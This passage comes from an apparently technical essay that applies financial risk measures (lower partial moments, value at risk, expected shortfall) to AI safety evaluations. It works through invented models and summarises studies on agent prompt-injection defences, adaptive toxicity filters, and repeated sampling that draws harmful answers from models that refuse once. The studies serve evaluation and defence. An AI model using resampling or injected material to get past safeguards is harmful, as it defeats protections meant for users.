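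Fishburn's model combines the lower partial moment, as the measure of risk, with the mean return. One option is preferable to another if its mean return is at least as high and its risk is no greater, and it is strictly better on at least one of the two. If the mean safety score is used as the return, Model B is preferable to A and C at every order. Model A is preferable to C at orders 0 and 1, but the two can't be ranked at order 2 because A has the higher mean and C has the lower risk. The mean safety score is a doubtful substitute for return, however. A measure of usefulness would be closer to Fishburn's idea, and it would also reveal a model that achieves zero shortfall by refusing every request.

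### Why the threshold should not be the model's own average

Spooner and Savani define the semivariance as the order-2 lower partial moment with the mean as its threshold. For the invented models, it is about 0.0123 for A, 0.0063 for B and 0.0169 for C. Model B never fails, but half of its answers are below its average, so harmless variation gives it about half the semivariance of Model A. Model C has the highest semivariance, although its order-2 lower partial moment with a fixed threshold of 0.5 is a quarter of A's.

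A threshold that moves with the model, such as its mean score, can also make an improvement look like an increase in risk. Suppose Model A's developer raised the scores of its 980 harmless answers from 0.90 to 1.00 and left the failures unchanged. The mean would rise from 0.884 to 0.982, putting the failures further below it and increasing the semivariance from 0.0123 to 0.0156. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the order-2 lower partial moment would stay at 0.0032.

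The below-mean version makes more sense when nobody can name a natural target. Slumbers and colleagues say that the right threshold depends on the setting, and their examples include the historical average of rewards, the expected reward from playing at random and the return on a risk-free investment. An evaluator could similarly use an older model's average score as the threshold to check for progress. But that score would be a poor threshold for defining failure, because the older model's average answer may have been safe or dangerous.

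### Comparing models at every threshold

An analyst can compare two models at every threshold instead of choosing one. If one model is at least as good at all of them, economists say it has *stochastic dominance* over the other. The dominance is *first-order* if the model's failure rate is no higher at any threshold and lower at some, and *second-order* if the same is true of its mean shortfall.

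The two are connected because mean shortfall adds up the failure rates at all lower thresholds. If $F(u)$ is the share of answers that score $u$ or less, then

$$\mathrm{LPM}_1(\tau) = \int_0^{\tau} F(u)\,du .$$

An answer that scores 0.3 counts as a failure at every value of $u$ from 0.3 up to the threshold, so with a threshold of 0.5 it adds its severity, 0.2, to the total before averaging. First-order dominance therefore implies second-order dominance. The reverse doesn't hold, because a model can make up for a larger number of mild failures with fewer severe ones.

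Second-order dominance settles some disagreements about weights. If one model dominates another, it is at least as good for everyone who prefers higher scores and is never risk-seeking. Bawa sought this kind of ranking. Any lower partial moment with a fixed threshold and an order of 1 or more will be no higher for the dominating model. Its variance and below-mean semivariance can be higher, because an improvement can raise either of them.

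The mean shortfalls of the invented models at six thresholds are as follows.

| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.008 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 0.6 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 0.7 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 | 0.016 | 0.064 | 0.040 |

A and C tie only at a threshold of 0.5. Below that, C has the smaller mean shortfall, and just above it A does, so neither dominates the other.

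Model B doesn't dominate either of the other two models. At a threshold of 0.9, half of its answers fall short, and it has the largest mean shortfall of the three. Someone who needed every answer to score at least 0.9 would have a reason to avoid it. Few people would set the threshold that high, and B is better than A at every threshold above 0.1 and below 0.8. Analysts can therefore limit the comparison to a reasonable range of thresholds, as long as they choose the range before they see the scores.

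### The threshold is a value judgement

An evaluator could make Model A win on mean shortfall by choosing a threshold of 0.6, or make Model C win by choosing 0.4. This is the most obvious objection to lower partial moments, and it also applies to the failure rate. For orders above 0, however, the threshold determines how severe each failure is as well as which answers fail. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the severity of A's failures from 0.40 to 0.50 and of C's from 0.10 to 0.20. This reduces the ratio between them from 4 to 2.5.

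The threshold at which the ranking changes depends on the order. At order 2, Model C keeps its advantage until the threshold reaches 0.7, so a statement such as "C is safer than A at order 2" is incomplete without the threshold.

Fixing the threshold before the test keeps evaluators from choosing one that favours a particular model after seeing the results. The threshold can still be a poor one, so evaluators also need to justify it by what the answers contain. For example, if a judge's rubric describes the lowest score at which an answer gives no usable help with a harmful act, that score is a natural threshold, and outsiders can read the rubric and disagree.

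Publishing the whole curve of mean shortfall against the threshold lets readers apply their own standard. It also loses no information about the distribution of scores, because the slope at each threshold gives the failure rate there. But when curves cross, as those of A and C do, they don't settle which is better, and somebody who must approve or reject a model needs a clear answer. It seems best to base the decision on a threshold fixed in advance and use the curve to show how much the decision depends on that threshold.

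Mean shortfall is less sensitive than the failure rate to answers close to the threshold. Suppose Model C's 80 failures had scored 0.49 instead of 0.40. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.48 would then cut the failure rate from 8% to zero. The mean shortfall would also fall to zero, but only from 0.0008, which is a tenth of Model C's actual mean shortfall. A judge who is slightly too harsh or too lenient near the threshold therefore has little effect on the mean shortfall.

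### Scores that only rank

Fishburn's outcomes were typically sums of money, and a loss of $20 is twice a loss of $10. The levels on a judge's scale may be only *ordinal*, ranking answers by harm without establishing how far apart they are. This is a more serious objection to orders 1 and 2 than the choice of threshold, because publishing a curve across a range of thresholds doesn't resolve it.

On an ordinal scale, an analyst may replace the scores with any others that keep the same order. Suppose Model C's failures score 0.20 instead of 0.40 and everything else stays the same. They still rank above A's failures, which score 0.10, and below the threshold, but C's mean shortfall is now 0.024, three times A's. If they score 0.48 instead, C's mean shortfall is 0.0016, a fifth of A's. The answers are in the same order in all three versions, so if the scale establishes only their order, the tie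 at 0.008 results from the particular numbers chosen as scores.

First-order dominance doesn't depend on the numbers used to label the levels, and neither does the failure rate if the threshold moves with them. An evaluator with ordinal scores can therefore report the share of each model's answers at or below each level. If one model's share is never higher than the other's, that model is at least as safe, however far apart the levels are. This comparison is inconclusive for Models A and C because A has more answers at the worst level (2% against none), but C has more below the threshold (8% against 2%).

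Choosing between Models A and C requires a fairly simple judgement about trade-offs. A has 20 severe failures and C has 80 mild ones, so C is preferable if one severe failure is worse than four mild ones. People can discuss that question by reading the answers, without agreeing on a numerical scale.

The ordinal problem also complicates Fishburn's reading of $k$ as an attitude. When losses are in money, their size is known independently, so a person's choices show how they feel about them. But squaring a judge's severity scores has the same effect as keeping $k = 1$ and using a scale on which the scores were already squared. The formula is therefore the same whether an evaluator prefers $k = 2$ because they are averse to severe harm or because they believe the judge's scale compresses it.

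Evaluators can still use mean shortfall for graded scores. They can give the intervals between levels a meaning by tying each level to an estimate of consequences, such as the number of people harmed, or by asking experts how many failures at one level are as bad as one at the next. Otherwise, they can recalculate the comparison under several plausible spacings of the levels. A ranking that holds under all of them doesn't depend much on the scale. If the ranking changes, as it does for A and C, evaluators should say which spacing their ranking relies on.

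## What do value at risk and expected shortfall add?

With a lower partial moment, the evaluator fixes a threshold and measures how many answers fall below it and by how much. With value at risk and expected shortfall, the evaluator instead fixes a share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%, and measures how bad those outcomes are. This avoids having to define failure in advance, but the choice of share can change the ranking, just as the choice of threshold can.

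### The edge of the tail and the average inside it

The *tail level* $\alpha$ is the worst fraction of outcomes that the evaluator considers. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss at the edge of that fraction. For a loss $L$, which here is 1 minus the safety score,

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha = \min\{\ell : P(L \le \ell) \ge 1-\alpha\} .$$

Value at risk at tail level $\alpha$ is the smallest loss that at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the answers do not exceed. Finance papers usually quote $1-\alpha$, so a label such as VaR95 means a tail level of 5%. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, give 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 as the common choices, which are tail levels of 10%, 5% and 1%.

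At a tail level of 5%, Model A has a VaR of 0.10, because 98% of its answers lose only 0.10. Model B has a VaR of 0.228. Model C has a VaR of 0.60, because only 92% of its answers lose 0.10, so the cutoff for the worst 5% falls among its failures. Model A therefore ranks first by VaR, but its VaR doesn't reflect its 20 failures at all. It would stay at 0.10 even if those failures were twice as harmful, as long as there were no more than 50 of them.

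*Expected shortfall* (ES) is the average loss within the worst fraction:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \mathrm{VaR}_u\,du .$$

With 1,000 answers and a tail level of 5%, an analyst sorts the answers by loss and averages the worst 50. Model A's worst 50 are its 20 failures and 30 harmless answers, so

$$\mathrm{ES}_{5\%} = \frac{20 \times 0.90 + 30 \times 0.10}{50} = 0.42 .$$

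Expected shortfall is 0.228 for Model B and 0.60 for Model C. Many papers call this measure conditional value at risk (CVaR). Rockafellar and Uryasev also list "mean shortfall" among its names, a term readers could confuse with the lower partial moment of order 1.

| Tail level | VaR of A | VaR of B | VaR of C | ES of A | ES of B | ES of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.228 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.228 | 0.60 |
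| 3.2% | 0.10 | 0.228 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.228 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.228 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.228 | 0.60 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.228 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.228 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.10 | 0.228 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.228 | 0.30 |

The ranking of models A and C by ES reverses at a tail level of 3.2%. Above a tail level of 2%, A's tail includes harmless answers as well as failures, and its ES is $0.10 + 0.016/\alpha$. C's failures fill the tail up to 8%, so its ES stays at 0.60 until then. The two are equal when $0.016/\alpha = 0.50$, which gives $\alpha = 0.032$. A reader should therefore prefer C if they care about the worst 1% of answers, and A if they care about the worst 5%.

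VaR has one advantage over ES in that it depends only on the order of the scores. An evaluator using an ordinal scale can still report that 95% of answers were at a given level or milder. ES, however, requires meaningful distances between levels, as mean shortfall does.

In general, ES is a weighted average of VaR and the average loss above it, as Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev explain in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints* (2002). For Model A at 5%, the weights are 0.6 on the VaR of 0.10 and 0.4 on the failures' average of 0.90, which gives an ES of 0.42. The 1999 paper defines ES as the average of the losses above VaR, which is correct when losses vary continuously, as Rockafellar and Uryasev assume there. Judges' scores take only a few values, so many answers can tie at VaR. Model A's 20 failures are the only losses above VaR, and they average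 0.90. Including the answers tied at VaR brings in all 1,000 answers and lowers the average to 0.116, so neither average equals ES. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the theory to distributions with such ties, including finite samples.

If losses were normally distributed, VaR and ES would add nothing to the mean and standard deviation. Rockafellar and Uryasev show that each would equal the mean plus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation, about 1.64 for VaR and 2.06 for ES at a tail level of 5%. This formula would give Models A and B the same ES, 0.347. Their actual ES values are 0.42 and 0.228, and they differ only because the two distributions have different shapes.

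### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

Investors who want a portfolio with a low ES face an awkward calculation, because the definition of ES depends on VaR, and VaR changes erratically as the portfolio changes. Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that doesn't require VaR in advance:

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha = \min_c \left\{ c + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(0,\ L-c)\big] \right\} .$$

An analyst picks a cut-off $c$, averages the excess of each loss over $c$ (counting the excess as zero for losses below $c$), divides by the tail level and adds $c$. The ES is the lowest result over all cut-offs. The results for Model A at a tail level of 5% are as follows.

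| Cut-off $c$ | Average excess | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.116 | 2.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.066 | 1.37 |
| 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.42 |
| 0.30 | 0.012 | 0.54 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

Raising the cut-off $c$ by a small amount $d$ adds $d$ to the formula's first term. It also reduces the excess of every loss above $c$, which lowers the second term by $d \times P(L>c)/\alpha$. While more than a share $\alpha$ of losses exceed $c$, the reduction is larger and the total falls. Once fewer than that share exceed it, the total rises. The minimum is therefore at the point where the worst share $\alpha$ of losses begins, which is VaR.

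Several cut-offs can tie for the minimum. At a tail level of exactly 2%, every cut-off from 0.10 to 0.90 gives Model A a result of 0.90, and VaR is by definition the lowest of them, 0.10. A slightly smaller tail level would raise VaR to 0.90 but leave ES unchanged.

Putting VaR into the formula gives

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,E\big[\max(0,\ L-\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)\big] ,$$

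so ES is VaR plus the mean excess loss beyond VaR divided by the tail level. That mean excess is a lower partial moment of order 1. A loss exceeds $c$ by exactly as much as the safety score falls short of $1-c$, so with $\tau = 1-c$,

$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha = \min_\tau \left\{ 1-\tau + \frac{\mathrm{LPM}_1(\tau)}{\alpha} \right\} .$$

For Model A at the 5% tail level, the minimum is at a threshold of 0.90, where its mean shortfall is 0.016, so ES is again $0.10 + 0.016/0.05 = 0.42$. If an evaluator publishes mean shortfall at every threshold, readers can therefore work out ES at every tail level. If one model's mean shortfall is no higher than another's at every threshold, its ES is also no higher at every tail level. Neither A nor C meets that condition against the other, which is why their ranking can change with the tail level.

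### Pass-or-fail data

Most safety benchmarks record only whether an answer failed. Suppose that a failure has a loss of 1, every other answer has a loss of 0, and the failure rate is $p$. If $p$ is at least $\alpha$, failures fill the whole tail and ES is 1. If $p$ is smaller, the tail contains a share $p$ of failures and a share $\alpha - p$ of harmless answers, so its average is $p/\alpha$. Together,

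$$\mathrm{ES}_\alpha = \min\left(1,\ \frac{p}{\alpha}\right) .$$

Expected shortfall (ES) adds no information about severity when it is computed from pass-or-fail labels. If the failure rate is below the tail level, ES is just the failure rate divided by the tail level. At a tail level of 5%, a failure rate of 2% becomes 0.40 and one of 0.1% becomes 0.02, so the ranking of models doesn't change. Above the tail level, ES is less informative than the failure rate, because models that fail 8% and 50% of the time both get an ES of 1.

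VaR on the same data is 0 if the failure rate is no higher than the tail level and 1 otherwise, so it works as a pass/fail test. AILuminate's 0.1% limit for its top grade is equivalent to requiring a VaR of 0 at a tail level of 0.1%.

### A fixed standard or a fixed share

ES describes a model's worst share of answers even when none of them failed, whereas a lower partial moment with a fixed threshold is then zero. Model B, for example, has a mean shortfall of zero at a threshold of 0.5, but its ES at 5% is 0.228. ES can therefore show how close the worst answers of an apparently safe model come to failing, and a developer can still track it after the failure count has reached zero.

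Tail measures can also penalise harmless differences. At any tail level between 12.5% and 100%, Model B has a higher ES than Model A, although B never fails. At a tail level of 10%, VaR ranks B last of the three. Raising Model A's harmless answers to a perfect score would cut its ES at 5% from 0.42 to 0.36, although its failures would be unchanged.

An evaluator can combine the two approaches by taking the ES of severity, which is zero for every answer at or above the threshold. At the 5% tail level this gives 0.16 for A, 0 for B and 0.10 for C. C now does better than A, whereas ordinary ES at the same tail level gave 0.60 for C and 0.42 for A. Most of the loss in each of C's failures is the distance from a perfect score to the threshold, which severity leaves out. When the failure rate is below the tail level, the combined measure equals the mean shortfall divided by $\alpha$, so it ranks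 such models as mean shortfall does.

The tail level also has to suit the rarity of the failures. Suppose a model's loss is 0.10 on harmless answers and 0.90 on one answer in a million. Its ES at 5% is 0.100016. The failures raise ES twenty times as much as they raise the mean, but ES is still barely above 0.10. Only a tail level near one in a million would make ES reflect mainly those failures.

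Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, argue that no single tail level is likely to suit all uses. They would use a small one for medical or legal advice and a larger one for casual conversation or creative writing, where excessive caution makes answers less helpful. Earlier work trained language models to improve the average reward of their worst responses at a fixed tail level. Liu and colleagues train one model that takes the tail level as an input, so the operator can change it without retraining. They report that this model nearly matches separate models trained for individual tail levels, and that adjusting the model's parameters to the tail level controls risk more reliably than describing the level in the prompt. Evaluators also have to choose a tail level, and can sensibly report ES at several levels chosen before the test.

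### Coherence

The best-known argument for ES over VaR is that VaR can behave badly when someone adds risks together. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four properties that a measure of risk should have and called a measure with all four coherent. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, credit that paper with starting the axiomatic theory of risk measures. For a measure $\rho$ and losses $X$ and $Y$, the properties are:

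- *Monotonicity:* if $X$ is never larger than $Y$, then $\rho(X) \le \rho(Y)$.
- *Translation:* adding a fixed amount $a$ to every loss adds $a$ to the risk, so $\rho(X+a) = \rho(X)+a$.
- *Positive homogeneity:* multiplying every loss by a positive number $b$ multiplies the risk by $b$, so $\rho(bX) = b\,\rho(X)$.
- *Subadditivity:* the risk of a total is no more than the sum of the separate risks, so $\rho(X+Y) \le \rho(X)+\rho(Y)$.

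The variance lacks monotonicity, since improving some answers can raise it. VaR lacks only subadditivity. ES has all four properties and is therefore coherent. The mean loss does too, so a measure can be coherent without being sensitive to rare failures.

Suppose a system has two components that fail independently, each 4% of the time, with a loss of 1. At a tail level of 5%, each has a VaR of zero, because more than 95% of its runs have no loss. The chance that at least one fails is

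$$1 - 0.96^2 = 0.0784 ,$$

or 7.84%. That exceeds 5%, so the system's VaR is 1 although the sum of the separate VaRs is 0. With twenty such components, at least one would fail on 56% of runs, and each would still have a VaR of zero.

ES doesn't have this problem. Each component has an ES of $0.04/0.05 = 0.80$, so the sum is 1.60. Both components fail together on 0.16% of runs, with a total loss of 2, and a single failure fills the remaining 4.84% of the tail. The system's ES is therefore

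$$\frac{0.0016 \times 2 + 0.0484 \times 1}{0.05} = 1.032 .$$

If the two components always failed at the same time, the system's expected shortfall would be 1.60, the sum of the components' expected shortfalls. The system's figure can't exceed that sum, however the failures are related.

Artzner and colleagues had financial institutions in mind, and it isn't obvious that an AI evaluator should care. Heath, who co-wrote the paper, also wrote a talk abstract with the same title, *Coherent Measures of Risk*. In it he objects that VaR can discourage diversification and doesn't let a firm allocate risk limits among its activities. The diversification objection has little bearing on a choice between Models A, B and C, because the buyer isn't adding their losses together. VaR doesn't reflect A's failures, which is reason enough not to rely on it for that choice.

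The complaint about limits does apply to systems with several parts. A developer might build an agent from a search component, a planner and a program that carries out actions, with a separate team responsible for each. If every team keeps its component within an ES limit, the ES of the total loss cannot exceed the sum of the limits. With VaR limits, the VaR of the total loss could exceed their sum even if every team stayed within its limit.

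This assurance depends on two conditions that AI systems may not meet. The harm to the whole system must be no more than the sum of the components' losses, and each component must behave in the system as it did in its own test. A search component that returns a slightly misleading document might cause almost no loss when tested alone but lead the planner to take a disastrous action. Subadditivity doesn't correct for this, because the component's test never recorded that loss.

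Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, proposes simulating the whole workflow instead. The example is a delivery business with three stages (demand forecasting, warehouse picking and delivery), any of which could use AI. An analyst gives each stage a distribution of losses, specifies how failure at one stage affects the others, runs the workflow many times and computes VaR and ES for the total loss. When data on an AI component are scarce, Perrier borrows a distribution from a similar non-AI process and adds a small probability $\varepsilon$ of an extreme failure. Unlike a sum of limits, the simulation can represent failures that spread between stages. But ES at a small tail level depends mostly on $\varepsilon$ and the size of the extreme losses, which experts may have to estimate by judgement.

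Subadditivity also gives no protection when an operator pools answers from different models. Suppose a company sends half its users to Model A and half to Model C. In the combined traffic, 1% of answers lose 0.90 and 4% lose 0.60, so

$$\mathrm{ES}_{5\%} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.04 \times 0.60}{0.05} = 0.66 .$$

That is higher than the ES of either model alone, 0.42 for A and 0.60 for C. The worst 5% of the combined traffic consists entirely of failures from both models, whereas A's own worst 5% includes harmless answers. Averaging the ES of separate models or hazard categories can therefore understate their combined ES. Failure rates and mean shortfalls don't have this problem, because their pooled values are plain averages when the numbers of answers are equal.

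### Scoring a forecast of tail risk

Suppose two teams predict a model's tail risk before release, and someone later wants to judge from the model's answers which prediction was better. Squared error works for predictions of the mean loss, because the true mean has the lowest average squared error. Statisticians call a quantity *elicitable* if some scoring rule gives the true value the best average score. VaR is generally elicitable, and the expression that Rockafellar and Uryasev minimise is a suitable score for it. Tilmann Gneiting showed in 2011 that ES is not elicitable.

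Models A and C illustrate why. At a tail level of 3.2%, both have an ES of 0.60. If a scoring rule for ES existed, a forecast of 0.60 would get a better average score than any other forecast on A's answers, and likewise on C's. On a half-and-half mixture of the two, the average score is the average of those two scores, so 0.60 would still be the best forecast. But the ES of the mixture is

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.022 \times 0.60}{0.032} \approx 0.69 .$$

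No scoring rule can reward 0.60 for both models and 0.69 for their mixture.

Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that forecasts of VaR and ES can be scored together. Once VaR is known, ES is the mean of a known quantity, VaR plus the excess loss divided by the tail level, and forecasts of means can be scored. This resolves the contradiction above because A and C have different VaRs at 3.2% (0.10 and 0.60), so their correct pairs of forecasts differ. Evaluators who compare forecasts with later results should therefore ask forecasters for both numbers. Evaluators who calculate ES from a fixed set of answers are not affected.

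### Unequal weights within the tail

ES gives every outcome in the tail the same weight, so it treats the worst answer in a thousand like the fiftieth worst. Acerbi (2002), in *Spectral measures of risk*, generalised it by letting the weight vary:

$$M_\phi = \int_0^1 \phi(u)\,\mathrm{VaR}_u\,du ,$$

where the weights $\phi(u)$ add up to 1 over all tail levels $u$. Acerbi worked out when such a *spectral risk measure* is coherent: no weight may be negative, and a worse outcome must never get less weight than a milder one. ES meets these conditions with a weight of $1/\alpha$ inside the tail and 0 outside it. VaR puts all its weight on the edge of the tail and none on anything worse, which breaks the second condition.

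A simple spectral measure is the average of ES at 1% and ES at 5%. It gives 0.66 for Model A, 0.228 for B and 0.60 for C, so C ranks ahead of A. If the 1% figure had less than 37.5% of the weight, A would rank ahead of C. The weights determine how heavily worse outcomes count, much as the order of a lower partial moment does, and they need the same kind of justification.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a spectral measure to stop AI agents from taking dangerous steps. Before each step, the system samples 200 possible outputs and gives each a penalty, based on rules and a language model's assessment. It then takes a weighted average of the penalties in the worst 5%. If this average exceeds what remains of the task's total penalty limit after deductions for earlier steps, the system rejects the step and tries another. After repeated rejections, it gives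 a safe standard response and ends the task.

Across four large models, this defence cut the success rate of attacks placed in the user's prompt from 76.89% to 45.15%, and that of attacks hidden in material the agent reads from 48.60% to 29.73%. When Pan and colleagues replaced the tail measure with an average on GPT-4o, the success rate of attacks in the prompt rose from 40.35% to 71.75%. This supports their claim that an average can overlook rare, harmful outcomes.

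Their evidence for unequal weights is less convincing. The weights grow exponentially with the rank of the outcome, but across the worst 5% the largest is only about 5% greater than the smallest. Equal weights would change the risk score by less than 3%, so in practice their measure is almost the same as plain expected shortfall. Yet removing the weighting raised the success rate on GPT-4o from 40.35% to 67.50%. That increase is hard to attribute to such a small difference, so the ablation may have changed something else too.

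Pan and colleagues also report their main results on attacks as success rates, which leave out severity. They do plot the distribution of costs and find a thinner tail than with other defences. But they measured those costs with the same scorer their system uses to reject steps, so the plot doesn't show harms the scorer misses.

### Controlling expected shortfall during use

An evaluation measures ES before release, but users and attackers may later send different kinds of prompts. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a filter during use to keep ES near a target. The method uses conformal inference, which sets limits from observed errors without assuming a particular distribution.

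In their language-model experiment, a classifier scores the toxicity of each possible response, and the filter withholds any response above a cut-off. The loss is the highest true toxicity among the responses that get through, or zero if none does. After each round the system calculates

$$c + \frac{1}{\alpha}\max(0,\ L-c) ,$$

which is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression for a single loss. If the result is above the target, the filter becomes stricter, and if it is below, the filter becomes more permissive. A separate learning rule updates $c$ so that it performs nearly as well as the best fixed value would have done.

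Chen, Shen and colleagues prove that the ES of all the losses up to round $T$ exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{T}$. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the prompts after seeing the filter's setting. It requires losses with a known maximum, a filter that can bring the loss to zero by withholding everything, and knowledge of the true loss after every round. To meet the last requirement, a real service would need to reliably check the toxicity of every response users see.

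They tested the method with Llama 3.2-3B at a tail level of 15% and a target of 0.1, using three streams of responses, one with stable toxicity, one that grew gradually more toxic and one with sudden jumps. In all three, ES settled close to the target, with larger fluctuations when the stream changed. A fixed filter, calibrated on the first 1,000 samples, kept ES well below the target by withholding far more responses than necessary. An existing toxicity classifier, rather than people, supplied the "human" scores, and the filter used a deliberately biased version of that classifier. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can correct one classifier's errors when another classifier's scores are treated as the truth.

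An ES target of 0.1 at a tail level of 15% would also allow 1.5% of responses to have the maximum toxicity if all the others had none. Smaller tail levels make the guarantee much weaker. The main constant in the bound on the quantity that the filter controls rises from about 14 at a tail level of 15% to about 109 at 5%. Reducing the term with that constant to 0.1, the size of the target, would take roughly 19,000 rounds at 15% and 1.2 million at 5%. These are worst-case figures, and the filter did better in the experiments.

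A long-run guarantee may be good enough for toxic language, because a stricter filter next week can make up for too many insults this week. But the method learns from harmful responses after users have seen them, so it offers little protection against a harm that would be unacceptable even once.

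## Should the tail be taken over prompts, repeated answers or deployment?

The measures so far give the same result for a list of scored answers however the list was produced. Model A's 1,000 answers could be single answers to 1,000 prompts, or 100 answers to each of ten prompts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt nine times and give a usable answer the tenth. The "worst 5%" can therefore mean the worst prompts, the worst of many answers to one prompt, or the worst events in a whole deployment. Two models can rank differently depending on which of these an evaluator means.

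### One failure rate, different risks per prompt

*Query risk* is the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one particular prompt when asked once. For a prompt $c$,

$$q(c) = P(\text{harmful answer} \mid c) .$$

The failure rate is the average query risk over all prompts. Suppose one model has a query risk of 1% on every prompt, while another always fails on 1% of prompts and never fails on the rest. Both have a failure rate of 1%.

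A test that asks each prompt once can't tell these models apart, however many prompts it includes, because a randomly chosen prompt has a 1% chance of producing a failure in either case. The evaluator has to ask the same prompt again. A prompt with query risk $q$ gets through $k$ independent answers without a failure with probability $(1-q)^k$, so the expected share of prompts with at least one failure is

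$$S_k = E\big[1-(1-q)^k\big] .$$

With 100 answers per prompt, the evenly risky model fails at least once on $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, of its prompts. The other model still fails on 1%. For any model with a 1% failure rate, the share of prompts with at least one failure is between 1% and 63%. It is highest when every prompt carries the same risk and lowest when the model always fails on some prompts and never on the rest.

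Even two answers per prompt give some information about the spread of query risk. The chance that both fail is the average of $q^2$, which equals the squared failure rate plus the variance of query risk. This chance is one in 10,000 for the evenly risky model and one in 100 for the other.

A developer could make the second model safe on this set of prompts by blocking the 1% that always fail. The evenly risky model has no such prompts, so its developer would have to change the model or check its answers.

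### Ten thousand answers to each prompt

Angell and colleagues measured how much ordinary testing misses. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark, without adding any trick to get past the models' safeguards. They first collected one *greedy* answer per prompt, in which the model always picks the most probable next word or word fragment. Then they sampled 10,000 answers per prompt with the usual randomness switched on.

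| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy answer | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 differ by about two prompts out of 313 when judged on greedy answers, but by 47 percentage points after 10,000 answers. Angell and colleagues also found that Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B when they sampled few answers per prompt, but less safe when they sampled 1,000.

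The right-hand column counts prompts that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000, so Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% is compatible with a failure rate as low as 0.0074% of answers. The two columns differ in how the model picked its words as well as in how many answers it gave per prompt, so a single random answer per prompt would have been a cleaner baseline.

Judge errors add up over repeated answers, just as failures do. Suppose a model never gave a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000. After 10,000 answers per prompt, 63% of prompts would appear to have failed. If false alarms were equally common for every model and prompt, they could account for at most 17.9% of prompts, which is Olmo-3-7B's result, and the other four models are above that. The judge might still misread one model's style of refusal more often than another's, so it would be worth having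 people read the rare answers that put a prompt in the right-hand column.

### Importance sampling

Ten thousand answers to 313 prompts come to more than three million answers per model. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with *importance sampling*, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They draw answers from a second model that gives harmful answers much more often, then correct for the difference. If $p(x \mid c)$ is the probability that the model under test gives answer $x$, $r(x \mid c)$ is the same probability for the second model, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

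$$\hat{q}(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i \mid c)}{r(x_i \mid c)}\,h(x_i) .$$

The second model produces answer $x$ with probability $r(x \mid c)$, so the $r$ in the denominator cancels in the expected value. This leaves the sum of $p(x \mid c)$ over all harmful answers, which is the query risk.

For example, suppose only one harmful answer is possible. The model under test gives it with probability 0.0001 and the second model with probability 0.2. Each time it turns up, it gets a weight of $0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005$. In 500 answers from the second model it should turn up about 100 times, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.0005/500 = 0.0001$, which matches the true probability. If the evaluator had drawn 500 answers from the model under test instead, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing no failure.

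Angell and colleagues compared estimates from 1,000 reweighted answers with estimates from 10,000 ordinary ones, and the two agreed for most prompts. Overall, they report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer answers for the same accuracy. The method also worked on harmless but leading questions, where they estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts. The reduction was largest for the rarer behaviour.

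The estimate is right on average only if the second model can produce every harmful answer that the tested model can. If it can produce some of them but rarely does, those answers would carry very large weights and most tests would miss them, so the estimate would usually be too low without looking unstable. The comparison with 10,000 ordinary answers can't rule this out for very small risks, because a prompt that failed once in 10,000 answers has an exact 95% interval whose ends differ by a factor of about 200. Some of the published estimates are far smaller than one in 10,000, down to five in a trillion, and nobody has checked them by direct sampling.

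The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial systems. The judge's mistakes carry over into its results. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single prompts and on models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. They describe how to extend the formula to longer conversations, but an evaluator would then also need a model of how users reply.

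### The same request in other words

A prompt is an awkward unit because people ask for the same thing in many ways. Angell and colleagues had another language model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request. It refused to paraphrase four requests related to biosecurity, which left 309. The paraphrases were rewordings that a different user might have typed, not attacks.

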